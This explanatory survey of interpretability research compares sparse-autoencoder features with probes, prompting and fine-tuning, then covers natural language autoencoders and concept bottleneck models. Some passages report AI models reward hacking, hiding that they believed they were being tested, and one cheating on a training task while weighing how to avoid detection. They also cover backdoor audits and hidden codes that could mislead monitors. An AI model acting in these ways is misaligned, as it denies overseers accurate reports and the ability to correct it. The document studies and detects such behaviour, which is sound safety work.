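A researcher who finds a good feature for a concept can use it to detect the concept in new text, or raise its activation to steer the model, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude. Simpler tools could already do both without a dictionary, usually for less money. Three studies from 2025 compared SAE features with these cheaper tools, and the cheaper tools mostly performed better.

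### The cheaper tools

Several of these tools start from texts labelled by whether they contain the concept. The simplest method averages the activation vectors in each group and subtracts one average from the other to get a difference-of-means direction. Projecting a new activation onto this direction gives a detection score, and adding a multiple of it to the activations steers the model.

A probe learns its direction w from the same examples. It computes w · x + b for each activation x, and training adjusts w and b until the result is positive for texts with the concept and negative for the rest.

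The difference of means and the best probe direction can differ, even with perfect data. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The concept adds 1 to the first coordinate, and some unrelated property of the text adds a random amount n to both. Texts with the concept then have the activation (1 + n, n), and the others have (n, n). The difference of means is (1, 0), which is what the concept adds. The best probe direction is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels n and leaves 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. This makes the probe the better detector, but steering with it would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect.

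To detect a concept by prompting, a researcher asks a language model whether the text contains it. To steer, they add an instruction such as "always mention baseball". Neither requires finding a direction inside the model. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on responses that contain the concept. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common version that uses less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

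### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on these methods and SAEs, using two layers in each of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used 500 concepts per layer, taken from published descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that mention it, and the model under study wrote 72 ordinary ones. The detection test also included harder cases in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

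The steering test measured how well each method could make a model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent its English was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, while a fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept gets 0.

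| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

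The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it. SAE features scored badly when Wu and colleagues chose them by their descriptions. When the researchers instead chose whichever feature best separated the labelled examples, the score rose to 0.917, so most of the gap came from choosing the wrong feature. But 0.917 is only slightly better than counting words, and a researcher who has labelled examples can compute a difference of means from them directly. Each labelled example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so the training set for one concept cost less than a cent.

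Choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering. The probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst tools for steering, as the example with two coordinates would suggest. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for both detection and steering, and it steers far better than any SAE feature they tried. Being limited to one direction therefore does not fully explain why the SAE features steer poorly.

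The gap between prompting and SAEs was wider in the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and SAE features scored between 0.14 and 0.19. With every steering method, the model followed instructions less well as steering strength increased.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so "mention this topic" is close to an ideal task for a prompt. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the automated process that produced the feature descriptions tends to describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

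### Steering with better labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reran the steering test on Gemma 2 9B with better descriptions. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and used the posters' own tags as labels. They counted an SAE feature as detected in a post when it was active on a large enough share of the post's tokens, and matched features to tags by how well the two agreed. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs.

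On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but less well than prompting. They nearly matched prompting when rated only on whether the output included the concept, so the descriptions were mostly right, and much of the remaining gap came from lower ratings for fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

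They credit the improvement to how they selected and labelled the features. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature and report that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept, so the tuning probably does not explain the better scores.

The rerun was also an easier test, because Jørgensen and Hansen searched the whole dictionary and kept the pairs that matched best, while Wu and colleagues started from a concept and had to use the best feature available, however poor. The rerun shows that some features in a dictionary both detect and steer a topic well, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a feature that does this for it. The LoRA scores also come from the original concepts, which may be harder than the Stack Exchange tags, since prompting did better on the tags too.

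A feature's description is a poor guide to whether it will steer the model. In May 2026 Anthropic assembled ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions, where only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features looked related to blue, but the text that most activated one of them was not specifically about blue. Someone choosing by name could also easily have picked the wrong feature in Anthropic's 2024 experiments, where raising "Gender bias awareness" increased bias, while a feature for neutrality significantly reduced bias on nine social dimensions with limited effects on the capabilities tested.

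### Detection when data are poor

An ordinary probe is hard to beat when clean labels are plentiful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore looked for situations where SAE features should help. If a feature already represents a concept, a probe built from a few features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in a small or messy dataset.

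They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained each SAE probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the model's raw activations, along with four other standard classifiers.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who chooses whichever method does best on validation data, and checked whether having SAE probes among the options improved the final test score. Choosing the best of many methods by their test scores would have biased the comparison toward SAEs. With ample, balanced data, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAEs also gave no meaningful advantage when the training data was cut to as few as two examples,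 or when one answer was much rarer than the other. The same was true when up to half of the training examples had the wrong label, in a test that compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, it scored 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature worked in every language Anthropic tried, but evidently some features with clear descriptions do not work across languages.

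The study also shows how a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary probes, which read only the last token, on 19.6% of them. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens, using a learned weighting. Across eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, probing performance rose slightly, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says that work on more ambitious SAEs can still be reasonable, as long as people don't confuse it with believing that current SAEs are great.

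### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had built Gemma Scope, so it had reason to hope for a better result. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in user prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful. For instance, a prompt might quote a dangerous request but only ask the model to repeat it in capital letters.

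An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite from a small set of meaningful features. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

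This is partly because the SAE discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, it lost almost nothing on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The dictionary could also lack the right features, which is plausible given how few of the true features most SAEs recovered in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a short list of features would miss many of the thousands of small clues that a linear probe can combine.

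The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, though it did not call SAEs useless or base the decision on any single result. Smith and colleagues were worried because, if SAEs were a large advance, somebody should have found more tasks on which they clearly beat a good baseline. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two are not wholly independent. But AxBench reached a similar conclusion with different people and tasks.

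Developers have since put probes to practical use. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently described systems in which probes screen all traffic and a language model that needs more compute checks only what they flag. The probes add almost no compute because they use activations the model already produces. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports using probes to catch models reward hacking (gaming the way their work is graded) in real time and at scale.

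### Neurons without labels

A probe still needs examples, but in the second of their two posts from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested what a researcher can do with only the model's own neurons, without labels or extra training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons for a concept based on the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and their readings under the J-lens. Shone and Dunlap then used a chosen neuron's activation as the detector and its output vector as the steering direction.

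These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods, which is more surprising because most SAE features did badly in AxBench. The neurons may have steered better because Shone and Dunlap selected them partly by what they add to the output, while ordinary feature descriptions cover only what activates a feature.

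A detector that needs no labelled examples is more useful for some concepts than for others. A language model can write examples about a topic such as baseball for less than a cent, so there is little reason to accept a weaker detector that works without them. But perhaps nobody has reliable examples of a model hiding its intentions, and a detector chosen without them could be the only one available at first.

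Shone and Dunlap also used neurons for auditing. They took models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger), and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. This identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped an auditor find out what it was. They then applied the same comparison to models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

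### Searching for the unexpected

In these audits the researcher does not know in advance which concept to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the real value of SAEs lies in this kind of discovery. They say that detection and steering start with a concept someone has already chosen, such as looking for dogs or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, while discovery produces the concept as its output. A researcher might ask which concepts predict that readers will click on a headline, or which ones a model represents while it does addition, and a probe cannot answer such questions by itself.

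"Unknown" here means only that the researcher could not have said beforehand which concept was the answer. For example, a researcher may be familiar with surprise but not know that it predicts clicks. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may do worse than simpler tools on known concepts, partly because a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation, but they think the negative results should not discourage people from using SAEs for discovery.

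The negative studies contain some support for this. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a feature for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well using punctuation alone. The team removed the difference and doubted they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's nearly perfect result by helping the team clean the probe's training data.

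Kantamneni and colleagues also found problems in datasets by examining features. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for ungrammatical text repeatedly failed to match the labels, and the mismatched sentences often looked ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the original label in 25% of cases. In another dataset, meant for telling human writing from AI writing, a punctuation feature revealed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space.

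But Kantamneni and colleagues could reproduce both discoveries without an SAE. They trained an ordinary probe and, for the AI-writing dataset, ran it over a large collection of text and found that it was most active on punctuation. SAE features revealed these problems first and with less effort, because the features already had descriptions. A feature list also separates several patterns that a single probe would blend together. The argument for using features for discovery therefore needs a test like the one AxBench provided for steering, comparing how many surprises each method turns up for the same amount of work.

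These examples concern flaws in datasets, but for safety it matters more whether features reveal something unexpected about a model. One example is the inner-conflict feature that Anthropic noticed when Claude 3 Sonnet denied remembering a word. In November 2025, Anthropic studied why a model gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that followed a statement of harmful intent. The researchers found a feature that was active in ordinary conversations when the model detected harm and offered a safer alternative. In the multiple-choice questions, this "refuse and redirect" feature worked against the parts of the model that select the correct option, so the refusal took the unexpected form of a wrong answer.

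The feature gave the researchers a hypothesis, which they then tested with steering experiments. It is reasonable to use a search to form hypotheses and a separate test to check them. But these cases are individual successes, and they do not show how often a search misses the important concept or misleads an auditor.

### From complete explanations to practical tools

Both of the largest industrial interpretability teams have since changed their priorities. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models and towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, favours those where it has an advantage over other groups, and measures its progress empirically.

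Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus on fully understanding models by splitting them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted.

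Researchers have found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but easier to translate its activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the main tool for this translation, the natural language autoencoder, in May. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the paper's lead authors, had earlier co-led the study of SAE probes.

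It resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of text in place of the list of active features. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation vector h from the residual stream and produces a description. The reconstructor produces an estimate of h, written ĥ, from that description alone. Training reduces the squared difference ‖h − ĥ‖², which favors descriptions that carry more of the information in h. Gradients cannot pass through a choice of words in the usual way, so the researchers use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction.

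Translating activations into sentences doesn't require anyone to label the activations or search a dictionary of millions of features, and a sentence can express a combination of ideas that no single feature represents. In one example in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the translated activations mentioned the rhyme "rabbit" before the model had written it.

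Auditors have also used the tool to find things they had not been told. During safety tests of Opus 4.6, translations indicated that the model sometimes thought it was being tested but did not write this. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the translations indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings about Opus with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents tasked with finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour.

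Training does not directly reward a description for being true. The reward depends only on the rebuilt vector, so a false detail can survive if it helps the reconstruction or doesn't harm it. The two models could in principle also come to use certain phrases as a private code, which would rebuild the vector well but mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative on average during training in three Claude models, but an auditor usually has to decide whether to believe a particular description. Fluent text makes that harder because it sounds equally convincing when it is wrong.

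A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the model uses what the description mentions, because the activation may contain information that has no effect on the answer. Translating activations takes far more compute than running a probe, since a full-sized language model has to write each description. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

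## Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A developer who knows in advance which concepts should matter can build them into the model instead of searching for them. The model first scores each concept, then computes its answer from those scores alone. Researchers used such models in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks and gave it its current name.

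### Two functions and two losses

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, g, maps an input x, such as an X-ray, to a score for each named concept. The second, f, maps the scores to a prediction:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

To build a concept bottleneck model from an ordinary network, a developer resizes one layer to have one neuron per concept and trains each neuron to match human labels. Every training example therefore needs concept labels c as well as the correct answer y, but the trained model needs only the input x.

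The task loss penalizes wrong predictions, and the concept loss penalizes wrong concept scores. A developer can add them together, with a number λ that determines how much the concepts count:

L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_concept(g_j(x), c_j)

Koh and colleagues compared this joint training with two schemes that train the functions separately:

| Scheme | g learns from | f learns from |
|---|---|---|
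| Independent | the concept loss | the true concept labels |
| Sequential | the concept loss | the scores of the finished g |
| Joint | both losses | the scores of g while g is still changing |

### Knees and birds

One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

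| Model | Knees: typical error in grades (root mean square) | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. On the knee task, the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The bottleneck probably worked so well on knees because radiologists use the same ten concepts when they assign the grade.

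Koh and colleagues also used linear probes to search the ordinary networks for the concepts. The probes misclassified 9% of the bird attributes, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. If a developer knows which concepts people will ask about, training the model to predict them works better than searching for them afterward.

The design's main attraction is that a person can correct a concept and see the prediction change. Suppose f averages two scores, each from 0 to 3. The model scores bone spurs at 3 and narrowing at 1, so it predicts grade 2. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the spur score to 0. The model runs f again and predicts 0.5.

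Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's concept scores with the true labels. In the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy in the bird task rose substantially, but only after several groups of attributes were corrected. When every concept was corrected, the independent models did best because their f was trained on true concept labels. A joint knee model with a very low λ got slightly worse when corrected.

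No radiologist or birdwatcher took part, so these results assume that people correct concepts without mistakes. The bird labels also make corrections look more useful than they would be in practice. To remove noise, the researchers used majority votes to give all birds of a species the same attributes, so a full set of correct attributes is strong evidence of the species. They acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic.

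A further experiment pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. During training, each species always appeared in the same kind of place, and the researchers shuffled the places for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the joint bottleneck in 48.2%. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training images showed that attribute against several backgrounds, and the bottleneck relied less on any one of them.

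### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) proposed a less restrictive design in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. A module in one layer rotates the axes of the activation space so that chosen concepts lie along them. The network does not have to predict concepts as an intermediate step.

The module first whitens the activations, which means that it gives every coordinate an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and removes all correlation between coordinates. For an activation vector z with average μ and covariance matrix Σ, it computes

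ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Whitened activations stay whitened under any rotation, so the module can rotate them to align its axes with the concepts. It looks for perpendicular axes q_1, q_2 and so on that make the average of q_j · ψ(z) as large as possible over example images of concept j. If two features are at right angles but tilted by 45 degrees from the coordinates, as in the earlier example, this step can rotate them into line with the coordinates. The example images can come from a separate collection, so the main training data needs no concept labels.

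The module replaces a normalization layer that many image networks already have. Chen and colleagues made the swap in four networks that recognise 365 kinds of place, then trained for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The average cosine similarity between images of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. The similarity stayed at about 0.74 in a network trained to classify the same concepts without whitening, which shows that a layer can predict concepts well without separating their directions.

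In concept whitening, only a few axes are matched to named concepts, but the later layers use all the axes. This is why whitening reduces accuracy so little, but it also means that the prediction doesn't have to depend on the named concepts. Whitening is mainly useful for showing what a layer represents. In a layer near the input, for instance, the images that scored highest on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background. Chen and colleagues point out that uncorrelated axes are a poor fit for some concepts, such as airplanes and sky, which tend to appear together.

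### How a score carries extra information

A concept such as fur is either present or absent, but a bottleneck model usually passes on a "soft" score between 0 and 1. The exact value can carry information unrelated to fur, an effect researchers call leakage.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain it with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. Suppose g produces these scores:

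| Animal | Fur | Tail | Fur minus tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Dog | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |

A person who reads the scores learns only that the animal has fur and a tail. But if f multiplies the difference by 100 and converts the result s into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), it gives a cat a 98% chance of being a cat and a dog a 2% chance of being a cat.

Joint training strongly rewards this trick. With the usual cross-entropy losses, the trick raises the concept loss by only 0.0005 and lowers the task loss from 0.69 to 0.02, compared with a model that scores both concepts at 0.9. Training would avoid the trick only if λ were above about 1,300.

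The trick also stops corrections from working. If a person looking at a dog correctly sets "fur" to 1, the difference becomes 0.08 and the model predicts "cat" with more than 99.9% confidence. If the person sets both concepts to 1, the difference is zero and the model's prediction is no better than chance.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a sufficient representation, which contains all the information about a concept, from a minimal one, which contains nothing else. The concept loss encourages only sufficiency, so other information can leak into the representation.

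Researchers now measure leakage with mutual information, written I, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses this score for each concept:

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, so the leakage score is the share of that uncertainty that the predicted concept removes but its true label does not. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the true label "fur" gives no information about the species. The predicted values 0.92 and 0.88 identify it completely, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value.

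### Leakage without joint training

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021), an early study of the same knee and bird data, suggested that joint training caused leakage. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage can occur even when g is trained without the task.

One experiment used handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", with every 4 and 5 removed from the data. Both concept labels were therefore "no" for every image and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. The researchers first trained g to predict only the concepts, then trained f to predict from g's scores whether the digit was odd or even. f was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

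This works because a score also reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the score helps identify the digit. Such a score could mislead a doctor in the same way. A model's score for "increased tremor" might predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremor itself does not predict it in the data.

Even meaningless concepts carry information. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of images and called each side of a plane a concept. They again predicted whether digits were odd or even, this time using only 0, 1, 6 and 7:

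| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the pixels reached 99% accuracy. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a list of concepts suits the task, especially if the list is long.

Whitening does not solve the problem either. In a whitened network, Mahinpei and colleagues could predict any of three digit concepts from any of the axes they tested, including axes assigned to a different concept. Whitening removes correlations between axes, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, a number that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

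*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a model that relies only on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. The paper's own design passed this test on two standard image collections, but a bottleneck built without human labels leaked strongly.

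### What it costs to stop the leak

The obvious remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no". In the example of the cat and the dog, both animals then have the same values, and f cannot tell them apart. Havasi and colleagues compared these hard concepts with soft ones on the bird photographs:

| Model | All 112 attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
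| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first model almost never got all the attributes right but still identified most of the species, so its scores must have carried other information. When the researchers corrected the models' concepts, the first model's accuracy fell and the hard models' accuracy rose.

Hard concepts lose some accuracy partly because the model predicts each one separately. It may then predict both "fur" and "scales", a combination that was not in f's training data. The last model in the table avoids this by predicting each concept from the image and all the earlier concepts. This removed nearly all of the accuracy gap with the soft models, but training took about five times as long. The model's two scores are almost equal, probably because all birds of a species share the same labels, so a model that recognises the species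 can fill in every attribute without detecting it in the image.

Hard values don't stop leakage completely, as the random concepts show. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) addresses that case by arranging concepts in a tree, where each branching point uses its own small set of concepts to make one part of the decision. It proves that if a bottleneck without a tree can preserve the classes with about d random concepts, where d is the number of dimensions in the image representation, a tree with m branching points needs about m times as many. This makes it harder for a model to succeed with irrelevant concepts. The proof assumes that flat boundaries can separate the classes.

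Other researchers have tried to keep soft scores and remove only the extra information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly while switching off random units.

### When the concept list is incomplete

A model that doesn't leak can only be as accurate as its list of concepts allows. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two of them are true. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can be right at most 75% of the time, because when those two differ, the third determines the answer. A jointly trained model with only those two concepts was right more than 90% of the time, because its scores for them also carried information about the third.

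When a concept list is incomplete, the model relies on leakage for its accuracy, so removing leakage makes it less accurate. Few real lists are complete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need.

Havasi and colleagues measure how complete a list is by dividing what the concepts reveal about the answer by what the concepts and the input reveal together:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

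If the concepts provide 3 bits of information and adding the image raises the total to 4, completeness is 0.75. A developer can estimate completeness before deciding whether to add more concepts.

**Side channels.** A developer can also add unnamed units next to the named concepts to carry the missing information openly. Guide Labs' language model has such a side channel. Koh and colleagues warned that the channel might also carry information about the named concepts, so that correcting one of them would have little effect. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, found this problem in jointly trained models with many unnamed units. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) report that side channels improve performance but introduce leakage, and propose three ways to reduce it.

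Havasi and colleagues got better results with their side channel, which made hard bottlenecks as accurate as leaky ones, and corrections still worked. This is probably because their f was trained on the true concept labels, so it did not have to get the same information from the side channel. A user can also switch the channel off to get a less accurate prediction based only on named concepts.

**Concept embeddings.** Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues preferred to give each named concept more room. Their model computes two vectors for a concept, c⁺ for when it is present and c⁻ for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

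ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

If the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 and a person corrects it to 1, the vector changes from 0.1 c⁺ + 0.9 c⁻ to c⁺. Training included such corrections at random, a quarter of the time for each concept, so that f learned to respond to them.

On a celebrity photograph task with only six concepts for 256 classes, this model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network without concepts. It also responded well to corrections. But both vectors depend on the whole image, so they can carry much more than the concept. The vectors for "white wings" clustered by bird species, which a label for white wings could not produce. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score of 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, though from a single training run. A low score can also mean that a model hardly uses its concepts. Another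 design in the same comparison scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The paper considers leakage benign if it supplies information the concept list lacks and leaves the information about each concept in a known place, where a person can change it. A sparse autoencoder feature that stands for one concept also meets the second condition, so searching a trained model for concepts and building them into its architecture have partly the same goal.

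To encourage this, the paper adds a third loss. It puts the true concept values into the bottleneck during training and penalizes the model if its prediction is still wrong:

L_int = L_task(f(g(x) with its concepts set to c), y)

The test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model had 500 unnamed units and the new loss, and the other was an independent bottleneck with very little leakage:

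| Measure | With 500 unnamed units | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Species right | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept detection (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The leaky model also gained more from corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in each of the two models, which shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting weights shared about 4.5. Without the new loss, the leaky model shared only 2.

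This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin corrections, but weaker evidence that the model is as interpretable as one that doesn't leak, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The gain of 26 percentage points suggests that information outside the 22 concepts determines the answer for about a quarter of the photographs, and the concept scores cannot explain those answers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and the alternative is a model that gets more than half the species wrong.

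That reply is convincing for someone who mainly wants to improve predictions by correcting concepts, but less so for someone who wants to rule out shortcuts, such as a medical model's reliance on which hospital took the X-ray. The unnamed units could carry that information, and the prediction could then fail at a new hospital even if every concept score were correct. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

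## Adding a concept layer to a model that is already trained

Few datasets have the concept labels that an ordinary bottleneck needs, and most developers work with a model somebody else trained. So since 2022, researchers have looked for ways to add a layer of named concepts to an existing model.

### Fitting concepts to a frozen image model

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the last layer of a finished image classifier and left all its other weights unchanged. The rest of the network turns an image x into an activation vector f(x). For each concept, such as stripes, they took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and trained a linear probe to tell them apart. The probe's direction c_i gives a score for concept i:

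s_i = f(x) · c_i / ‖c_i‖²

A new final layer computes the answer as a weighted sum of these scores. Training pushes most of its weights to zero so that a person can read the rest. The concept images don't have to come from the classifier's training data.

Without example images, CLIP can supply the concept directions. It was trained on captioned images to place pictures and text in one space, so its vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the direction for that concept. This works only if the classifier is built on CLIP's image encoder, and CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts, such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for.

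With concepts from labelled images, the results were:

| Task | Concepts | Original model | Concepts only | Concepts plus bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object | 170 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| 200 bird species | 112 | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Malignant skin lesions (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| The same, on another image collection | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

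Eight concepts were nearly enough for the first set of skin images, but 170 general ones could not separate 100 kinds of object. The bypass in the last column is a side channel, a second linear layer r that reads the whole activation vector and corrects the concept-only answer:

ŷ = g(s) + r(f(x))

It recovers most of the lost accuracy but reduces what *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) calls faithfulness to the bottleneck.

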